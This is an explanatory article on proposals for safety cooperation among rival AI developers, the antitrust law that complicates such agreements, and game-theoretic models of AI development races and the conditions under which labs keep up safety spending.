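# Proposals for Safety Cooperation Among Competing AI Developers, and the Antitrust Law That Stood in Their Way

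## Who proposed that rival AI developers cooperate on safety, and when?

Safety cooperation among artificial intelligence (AI) developers means that companies competing to build advanced AI agree to take certain precautions. They might agree to test systems before releasing them, to tell each other about accidents, or to hold back a product that none of them can yet make safe. Between 2013 and 2021, a small number of researchers at a few institutes and at the company OpenAI developed the case for such agreements. Few rules on AI existed then, and these researchers asked what developers could do on their own. One obstacle was competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition. An agreement between rivals to take precautions can look like an agreement to slow down development.

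### The field before 2023

Companies did much of the leading AI research in those years. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) described their role as outsize compared with that of universities and governments, and named OpenAI and DeepMind, part of Google, among the leaders. People in the field call such organisations AI labs, whether they are companies or non-profits. Most of their systems were narrow, each built for one kind of task, such as recognising speech or detecting fraud. Some labs were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hua and Belfield prefer a broader term, transformative AI, for AI that would change society and the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

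*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) found hardly any regulation aimed at AI, even counting industry self-regulation and international standards. It was also unclear how existing laws would apply. Two years later, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal going through the legislature. The industry did have a forum, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with about a hundred partners ranging from the large Western technology companies to Amnesty.

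Few people worried about advanced AI, and they worked mainly at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and on OpenAI's policy staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised conferences and open letters. These people read one another's work and thanked one another, and the same names appear in many of the documents.

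### Why a race might end badly, and why the remedy is suspect

Suppose several labs are building similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. If one lab cuts its safety testing to save time, its chance of finishing first rises and the others' chances fall, so they cut their testing too. Each lab then has roughly the same chance as before, but every system is more dangerous, a result known as a race to the bottom on safety. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a very accurate image-recognition model before its engineers have properly checked how it behaves in the real world, because a competitor might get to the same niche first.

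Social scientists would call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues used a slightly weaker definition than the usual one. They started from a version that the social theorist Jon Elster drew from Thomas Schelling, in which each party does better by not cooperating *whatever* the others do. Askell and colleagues required only that each party do better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. The difference matters because expectations can change. A lab that cuts corners only because it thinks its rivals will do the same might stop if it no longer thought so.

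Askell and colleagues argued that a race to the bottom on safety is like pollution, where companies' failure to cooperate hurts the public as well as the companies. Many other collective action problems among companies benefit everyone else. In a price war, which Askell and colleagues used as an example, all the sellers would be richer if they could stop, but their customers benefit because they can't. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent sellers from agreeing to end that competition.

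Competition authorities have reason to be wary of any talks between rivals. A company that doesn't know what its competitors will charge or launch next has to keep its prices down and its products improving. Hua and Belfield call this lack of knowledge strategic uncertainty, and describe preserving it as one of the purposes of the European rules. Safety talks can unintentionally reduce it. For example, if two labs promise each other six months of testing before any release, each learns something about the other's launch date.

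The main American antitrust provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade; its European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Fines in Europe can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and private damages claims can far exceed the fine. Hua and Belfield point out that companies might therefore avoid lawful cooperation because they weren't sure it was legal.

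### A chronology, 2013 to 2021

- October 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest in which each team can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), *Racing to the precipice*.
- January 2017: a conference at Asilomar in California drew up a list of 23 principles. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Race Avoidance", is "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
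- April 2018: OpenAI published its Charter, with a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Later writers call this promise the Assist Clause.
- July 2019: Askell and colleagues set out why competing labs might cooperate on safety out of self-interest, and which conditions would make them likelier to do it.
- 2020: the Future of Humanity Institute published its report on the Windfall Clause, a proposed advance promise by AI companies to give away a share of extremely large future profits.
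- April 2020: Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, collected ways for AI developers to prove their claims about safety, and added an appendix on cooperation and antitrust law.
- July 2020: Cullen O'Keefe posted *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2020) online, proposing that a professional body of engineers forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The argument appeared as a working paper, O'Keefe (2021), *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, in September of the following year.
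- 2021: Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation under European competition law. Their volume of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* bears the date spring 2021, though CSER announced the paper only on 23 November.

### From a model to a principle

The idea that rival developers might make a pact entered this literature almost in passing. Armstrong and colleagues wrote eight pages, most of them algebra, about how much safety each team gives up when it competes with others, with only a few sentences on what to do about the race. Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom were at the Future of Humanity Institute, which issued the report; Carl Shulman worked on it, according to MIRI, while he was a research fellow there. They suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects, and perhaps "agreements to allow the teams to move away from the Nash equilibrium",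 the point at which no team can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. They also say that encouraging teams to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce their number. Competition authorities routinely examine both agreements and mergers between rivals, but the paper does not mention competition law.

With the Asilomar principle, an idea that had been one theorist's remark gained thousands of signatures. The text of the Future of Life Institute's page counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, while the counter on the same page shows 5,720 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, both named in a Newsweek headline of 31 January 2017 that is cited in Wikipedia's article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. *Getting democracy wrong*, by Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary and Mél Hogan of Queen's University, classes the principles among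 the "industry-driven" ones and gives the wealth and power of many signatories as a reason to examine them critically.

The principle leaves open who would cooperate with whom, what counts as cutting a corner, and what should happen to a team that cuts one. None of the 23 principles mentions competition law. One opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons, but that concerns governments more than companies. The organisers did recognise why developers would race. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, listed money, prestige and market power as the rewards for winning.

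OpenAI's Charter went further in one respect, because it was a company's promise about its own conduct. OpenAI explained that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

### The OpenAI paper of 2019

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote the first long treatment of cooperation as a business problem while affiliated with OpenAI. Askell trained as a philosopher, Brundage worked on AI policy, and Hadfield is a legal scholar who also held a post at the University of Toronto. Askell, Brundage and their colleague Jack Clark signed the plain-language summary that OpenAI published on 10 July 2019.

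They used "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Two labs that both do this can still compete as hard as they like over everything else, a point OpenAI repeated in nearly the same words in its summary. This matters legally as well as economically, because an agreement to stop competing is the kind of thing that antitrust law most clearly forbids.

The paper's affiliation with OpenAI may count against it, because OpenAI was one of the competitors whose behaviour was in question, and companies have an interest in showing that they can regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation. But they don't argue that governments should stay out, and they write in the summary that legal and political mechanisms will be important too.

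A weaker part of the argument is the premise that many AI companies would prefer to build safer systems if they could be sure that their rivals would do the same. Without this premise, there is no collective action problem to solve, because companies are already doing what they want. The paper presents it as a belief, citing as support that labs increasingly had safety and ethics teams and that large technology companies were adopting principles, with some even calling for regulation. This evidence is suggestive, but a company can do all of these things without giving up much. The authors were well placed to know what people at one lab thought, but had to guess about the others.

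### Enter the lawyers

By the middle of 2019, the people making the economic case for cooperation already knew that antitrust law posed a problem. Haydn Belfield of CSER had written an unpublished manuscript on antitrust objections to the Windfall Clause by March 2019, four months before the OpenAI paper and about a year before the Windfall Clause report. The OpenAI paper also cites work by O'Keefe, then forthcoming, on a form of self-regulation that would comply with antitrust law.

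Brundage and 58 co-authors, including Askell, Hadfield, Belfield, O'Keefe (listed under OpenAI) and staff of Google and Intel, wrote a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. The report warns that being named as an author does not mean endorsing every part. Among other questions, it considers whether a developer can verify that its competitors are following best practice and not cutting corners. The group's first joint statement of the antitrust problem takes up about a page in the appendix, which explains that collaboration between competing labs can violate antitrust law even when it serves that purpose. The appendix notes that American courts have consistently rejected the defence that a restriction on competition was good for safety. Brundage and colleagues still thought that joint work could be lawful if the labs adopted the right procedures.

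The leading American case on the safety defence is awkward for proposals that rival AI developers cooperate on safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would tempt engineers into shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. O'Keefe notes in a footnote that the engineers' argument closely resembles the argument against racing in AI, for which he cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2013 race model.

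O'Keefe looked for a way around the case. A court would automatically condemn most agreements among competitors to refuse to make a product, but he thought there was a respectable argument that it would first weigh the good and bad effects of an engineers' code prohibiting unsafe AI. He did not claim that the court would then uphold the code.

Hua and Belfield were more optimistic, concluding that cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns if the parties structured it carefully. Shin-Shin Hua was a practising antitrust attorney at British Telecom and a research affiliate of CSER, where Belfield was a research associate. Their analysis covered European law and assumed that cooperation was worth having. They gave a few reasons for thinking it feasible but expressly left aside whether companies would want to cooperate. None of these legal opinions had been tested, since no court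 had ruled on a safety agreement between AI labs.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, still thought that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together even where the benefit is demonstrable. In 2026, a contributor to Lawfare wrote that a coordinated pause in development was possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among rivals has to be lawful, or the labs' own attorneys will advise against it. It also has to be credible, because a lab that doubts its competitors' word will go back to racing.

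## Why would competing developers spend too little on safety?

How much testing a developer will cut to save time depends on how much the time is worth and on what its rivals are doing. Armstrong and colleagues built their 2013 model to work out how much competing teams would end up cutting.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In one model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.8 and safety 0.6 scores 1.2 and loses to a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.1, which scores 1.3.

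After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. A careless team can rarely overtake a more skilful one when µ is 10, but nearly always can when µ is 0.1.

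Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, because the team gets s if it wins and (1 − e)s if the rival does. The gain from lowering safety is therefore εse/µ. The loss from added danger in races the team would have won anyway is ε/n. The two are equal when s = µ/(en), which is the Nash equilibrium of this race. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

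With three teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team picks a safety level of 2/3, and one race in three ends in disaster. A team that lowered its safety level by another 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005, which is worth about 0.0033 to it, but it would lose the same amount through the added danger. All three teams would be better off at total safety, where each could expect a payoff of 1/3, compared with 2/9 in the race.

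### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability x, but nobody else's. In this case, stronger teams take more precautions, since a strong team will probably win without skimping on safety.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends on the gap ∆ (delta) between the best team and the second best. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety at least ∆ below the leader's level, s, which would give it at most about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than ∆/e without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

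| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en); zero once µ reaches en |
| Its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while µ is below en − e + 1; beyond that, (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | ∆ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) while µ is below e; beyond that, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

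Take the same three teams, still with µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that their capabilities turn out to be 1.8, 1.4 and 0.5. The strongest team wins in all three cases. If nobody knows anything, its safety level is 0.67. If it knows only its own capability, the level is 0.6. If it can see a rival just 0.4 behind, the level is 0.4, and the risk of disaster has gone from 33% to 60%. In this draw the strongest team is more capable than usual and its lead a little smaller than usual: on average it has a capability of 1.5 and leads by 0.5. The averages over all possible draws therefore differ less. Putting other values into the formulas gives these averages:

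| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 75% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. But extra teams make the race safer when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with enmity at e = 0.5 and the importance of skill at µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

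Total ignorance is the safest condition in every case. The order of the other two can change, as it does in the last row of the table, where skill and enmity are both low. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that one might encourage teams to share what they know in races like this, and to keep it to themselves in others. They added that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

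"Racing to the Precipice" described AI research in 2013 as close to the condition of total ignorance, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. That description does not fit labs well now that they publish their scores on the same tests as their competitors. The paper's model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who can penalise ordinary companies for carelessness long before a disaster. In the model, the disaster itself is the only penalty.

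### Why the usual pressures may be weaker for AI

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue, and regulators or industry bodies set minimum standards. Companies can still race to the bottom, but the "bottom" is a level of safety that buyers and regulators generally accept. They gave several reasons to expect less of this protection for AI.

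One reason is that buyers can't tell how safe a system is. They can't inspect a complex machine learning model for hidden faults, and even its developers find its decisions hard to explain. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but that is a poor method if a failure might be irreversible. The problem isn't unique to AI. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate either. People fly because they trust somebody else to have checked it.

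It therefore matters more whether anyone can check how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues thought that in 2019 nobody could do this well. Neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most modern AI, accept so many possible inputs that no one can try them all. A company may sincerely overrate the safety of its own product and spend too little on precautions. A regulator with the same poor information may be too strict or too lenient.

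Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues mention that Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Their AI example is software that estimates whether an accused person should stay in jail before trial. A court buys the software, but the accused suffers from its errors. Liability law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only if someone can trace the harm to that company, and only up to what it and its insurers can afford. A company that would go bankrupt in a moderate disaster has no further financial reason to prevent a far larger one.

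Finally, AI capabilities might jump suddenly. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a lab with a system a decade ahead of everyone else's in cyber attack and defence might be able to undermine its competitors before customers or courts could react. They treat such jumps as a hypothesis that other researchers dispute, but note that very fast progress without a jump could also outpace the law.

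Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives much the same explanation. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Askell and colleagues assume throughout that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. They use it as a worst case, because other motives would mostly push companies towards more care.

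### How much depends on coming first

This leads to a race only if developers gain by being early. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of being first. A company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and acquire chips, data and talented staff before others want them. But they concede that a latecomer can use the leader's research for free, learn from the leader's mistakes about what customers want, and wait until the rules are settled. They cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and they describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

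They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. In a race without one, companies compete to stay ahead, and the pressure to cut corners depends on how close their competitors are. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure how much of the racing comes from the prize. He modelled three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab goes too fast because it wants to beat the others and because it considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In his main scenario, competing labs finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to suit the labs as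 a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

If Gan removes the prize first, more than 90% of that difference in risk disappears. But the figure depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference. That average falls to 44% when he assumes that full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Removing the first-mover advantage would therefore greatly reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

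These percentages are less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The other forces he considers explain only a small part of that choice, so the contest has to explain the rest. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the behaviour he assumed.

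Gan's thought experiment about open research makes the logic clearer. If every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's work would advance all the others and expose that lab to the full danger. In the model, the labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about rival countries, argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than the racers think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the 2013 model, smaller benefits from winning correspond to lower enmity. A lab that expects to keep doing good business in second place has little reason to take risks with safety to finish first.

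### Which results have survived

The claim that having many competitors is dangerous has held up best. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts more of its resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but below the critical number of firms it can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend part of the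 extra resources on precautions.

Gan also finds that adding labs raises the total risk in the cases he calculated, even where each lab slows down a little. Neither model reproduces the 2013 exception, in which extra teams crowd out weak teams that gamble. That exception arises only when teams differ in skill and each team knows only its own.

The finding about information has held up less well. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a team that sees a close rival knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its model, a higher score only improves a country's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter m. As m grows without limit, the model reproduces the 2013 results for the case where both countries know each other's capability. When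 m is lower, luck matters more and a small cut in safety improves a country's chances less. Open knowledge then becomes safer than secrecy, below about m = 6 in the case the paper plots. It is still at least as safe for countries to know nothing about capabilities as for each to know its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed that it was far behind the Soviet Union and built quickly. By 1961, when it learned that it was ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to fit their model, so the cases show how secrecy could make a race more dangerous but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

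There is also some doubt about whether leaders or laggards take the risks. In the 2013 model, when all capabilities are public, a team far behind does no harm because it can't profitably overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise found that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. People seem to take falling behind less calmly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their unsafe choices reflected early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. The participants were not running AI companies, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lab that has fallen behind will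 accept its position.

Models of the race between developers differ most on whether the prospect of a worse disaster would restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not. In its model, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe ruins winner and loser alike. Each developer therefore subtracts the same loss whether it moves first or waits, so the size of the loss does not affect its decision.

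The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia reached a different answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) by making different assumptions about what firms can lose and how they can respond. In their model, two firms earn profits throughout, and a disaster would end those profits. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race. At levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

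Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never see a rival react. When firms can react, information also shows each firm whether its rival has stopped. In an earlier model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm immediately sees what the other does. Both firms then stop by a definite point, though possibly later than a firm without competitors would. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

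Their later paper describes a delay of this kind that AI companies already have, the time between building a system and releasing it. The longer a firm can hide a new capability, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempted it is to push ahead while its rival holds back.

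## What makes rivals cooperate without being forced to?

A lab that expects its rivals to take precautions may take them too, or it may skip them to get ahead. To understand what decides this choice, Askell and colleagues wrote down what each outcome would be worth to a company, worked out when cooperating has the higher expected value, and looked for ways to make cooperation more likely.

A company cooperates, in their sense, when it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level while competing on everything else. Some business writers call this mixture "coopetition". A company that lets its investment fall below that level defects.

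Cooperating on safety would be harder to separate from ceasing to compete in practice than in theory. The precautions Askell and colleagues list include being willing to delay a release until the company has established that the system is safe, and to abandon projects that can't meet a high standard. Two labs that agree to spend a tenth of their budgets on testing are still competing to release first, but if they agree to hold back their next models until both have passed the same test, they stop competing on release dates during the delay.

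### The payoff table

Suppose that two labs each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each of the four possible outcomes is worth something to the first lab:

| | The other lab cooperates | The other lab defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab cooperates** | a | b |
| **This lab defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the first lab's view, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is the better bet if

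p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the lab's expected payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its expected payoff from defecting. The other lab makes the same calculation using its own payoffs and its own estimate of how likely the first lab is to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues speak of a minimum level of trust without giving a formula for it, but one follows from the inequality. Against a cooperative rival, a lab gains a − c by cooperating. Against a defector, it loses d − b. If both amounts are positive, cooperation pays when

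p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Take a = 10, b = −4, c = 8 and d = 2. The lab gains 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 6 by cooperating with a defector, so it has to think cooperation more than three times as likely as defection. In other words, p must exceed 0.75. Changing the payoffs changes the trust it needs:

| Payoffs | Factor that has changed | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = −4, c = 8, d = 2 | (starting point) | 0.75 |
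| b rises to 0 | Low exposure | 0.5 |
| b rises to 0 and c falls to 4 | Low exposure and low advantage | 0.25 |
| Only a changes, to 14 | Shared upside | 0.5 |
| Only d changes, to −2 | Shared downside | 0.5 |
| Only c changes, to 12 | Low advantage, in reverse | No level is enough |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Even a lab that was certain its rival would cooperate would defect, because it would get 12 instead of 10. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 10.

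The other rows are what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each side does best to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise. More trust can therefore lead both sides to cooperate in a stag hunt, but not in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

In some other games, trust does harm. If one lab's safety research would protect everybody, each lab might prefer to leave the work to the other, and would do less of it the more it trusted the other to do it. Askell and colleagues make an exception to their advice for games of this type, where each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

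### The five factors

Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation likelier. High trust is a higher p. The other four are changes to the payoffs: shared upside raises a, low exposure raises b, low advantage lowers c, and shared downside lowers d. (A footnote in the paper appears to swap b and c, but the table and the inequality are clear.)

OpenAI's summary gives examples for most of the factors that encourage cooperation. For shared upside, it cites Risk Salon, a series of events where people who work on fraud and compliance at different companies discuss their methods, since all of them gain from managing risk better. For shared downside, it cites the Three Mile Island accident, after which the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body.

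Low exposure means a careful company loses little if another is careless. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer that switched had little to fear from one that didn't, because the other could not sell its products there. Low advantage means a company gains little by being careless. A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that doesn't fit most devices.

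These last two examples are less encouraging than they appear. Rivals cooperated on solder mainly because of a law. Market pressure sustains cooperation on USB, but only because customers find out immediately when a plug doesn't fit. Someone who buys an AI system can't easily tell whether its developer skipped half the tests.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a lab can show that it has little to gain from defecting, its rival has a reason to trust it, and that trust makes the lab more confident too. Distrust can spread in the same way. A lab's openness about its plans may therefore determine whether a rival's p ends up above or below the threshold.

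Some features of the AI race make cooperation less likely in several ways at once. When two labs are nearly level, each has more to gain by cutting corners on safety, and each trusts the other less because it knows this. Labs may also disagree about how dangerous their systems are. A lab that sees little danger expects to lose little by being careless, so more cautious labs have reason to fear that it will get ahead of them.

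### Why more rounds help

Real labs interact repeatedly, with each release. Askell and colleagues point out that this gives each lab a reason to cooperate early, to earn trust for later cooperation and avoid retaliation for defecting.

They give no figures, but the table is easy to extend. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma above, with c = 12, and after each round there is a 50% chance of another. A cooperative lab cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. An uncooperative lab always defects.

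Two cooperative labs can each expect to earn 10 a round for two rounds, or 20 in total. A lab that defects against a cooperative one gets 12 in the first round and then, on average, 2 from one more round, for a total of 14. A lab that starts by cooperating with one that always defects gets −4 and then 2, for a total of −2. Two labs that always defect get 4 each. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a lab does better by cooperating if p, the probability that its rival is cooperative, exceeds 0.5. If the chance of another round is 80%, p needs to exceed only about 0.17. If that chance is below 20%, a lab does better by defecting even if it is certain its rival is cooperative.

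Very fast progress is a problem for the argument that rivals will cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. If one system could put its developer years ahead, or if progress were too quick for anyone to respond, there might be no next round that mattered. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that rapid development may be more like a single round than a repeated game, even if no lab makes a sudden leap. Elsewhere they write that single-round examples are more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic, but that is true only if the labs expect to have time to retaliate.

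Trust has a slightly different meaning when labs can respond to each other. A lab needs to believe that its rival will cooperate if the lab does and stop if the lab defects, because it has no reason to cooperate with a rival that would do so regardless.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the 2019 paper contains no formal model of the race, and they have since examined the threat of retaliation in a model of their own. In it, both firms keep their capabilities level with the progress of safety research, and if either breaks away, both race forever. They show that this threat can sustain restraint exactly when each firm would earn at least as much from permanent restraint as from permanent racing, provided that the danger is not so great that nobody would believe the threat.

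The delay between building a system and releasing it weakens this threat. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms might benefit from letting outside evaluators see their internal progress. However short the delay, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

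Cooperation in their model also differs from cooperation in the 2019 paper. The firms can't speed up safety research, so they can be careful only by going more slowly. The model therefore supports the general point about retaliation, but it can't show whether labs could keep up their safety spending while racing as hard as before.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues proposed four ways to make cooperation more likely. They thought each would help with at least one of the five factors and was unlikely to do much harm to the others.

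The first way to encourage cooperation is to correct false beliefs. Some people thought they could safely ignore the risks of AI, and others thought that companies' interests conflicted more than they did. Askell and colleagues also objected to an unwarranted focus on relative gains. Under the original payoffs, a lab that cares only about its margin over its rival values mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 0, defecting alone at 12, and cooperating alone at −12. It will always defect, even though cooperation was possible when labs cared about their absolute payoffs. A change in what labs care about, or in what they think others care about, can therefore change all four payoffs. Public statements such as the Asilomar principles are also meant to raise trust by letting everyone know that concern about AI's risks is widespread.

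Joint research is the second strategy. Labs might work together on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended), share datasets for safety research, or develop defences against faked video and audio. If the work makes precautions cheaper, it reduces both how much a careful lab can lose to careless rivals and how much those rivals gain. Researchers who work together also learn what the other side is doing, which helps build trust, and joint projects with obvious public benefits make the shared gains from cooperation more concrete. In 2019 there was little joint research across companies or borders. Askell and colleagues blamed commercial secrecy, the difficulty of separating research code from product code, and differences of language and culture. They added that any joint work must comply with antitrust law.

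Askell and colleagues also wanted labs to open more of their work to scrutiny. A lab can explain why it released or withheld a system, invite outsiders to visit, or pay people to find faults. This is meant to raise trust and reduce both exposure and advantage, since a lab has less to gain from cutting a corner if it expects others to notice. Labs could open up gradually, each revealing a little more as the other did, so that neither had much to gain by backing out at any step. But Askell and colleagues did not want full transparency, because some information is private and some would help people misuse a system. Another reason for care is that, in the 2013 race model, a lab may cut more corners when it learns that its rival is close behind. It is probably safer for a lab to show a rival how it tests its systems than how capable they are.

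The fourth and last strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones, which could affect all five factors. Askell and colleagues suggested praise and criticism, money from governments or charities, legal penalties, and early access to the latest computing hardware. In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville summarised a review he had written with Seth Baum, which divides solutions to collective action problems in AI into government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. This strategy draws on all three. Of the four strategies, it goes furthest beyond what rivals can arrange among themselves, because only a government can impose legal penalties.

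### What the table leaves out

Askell and colleagues knew that the table was too simple. Companies can invest any amount in safety, rather than only choosing whether to cooperate or defect. They may also defect unintentionally, if they don't foresee what will happen when they spend very little on safety. And each may find it hard to tell whether the other is keeping an agreement, especially a vague one.

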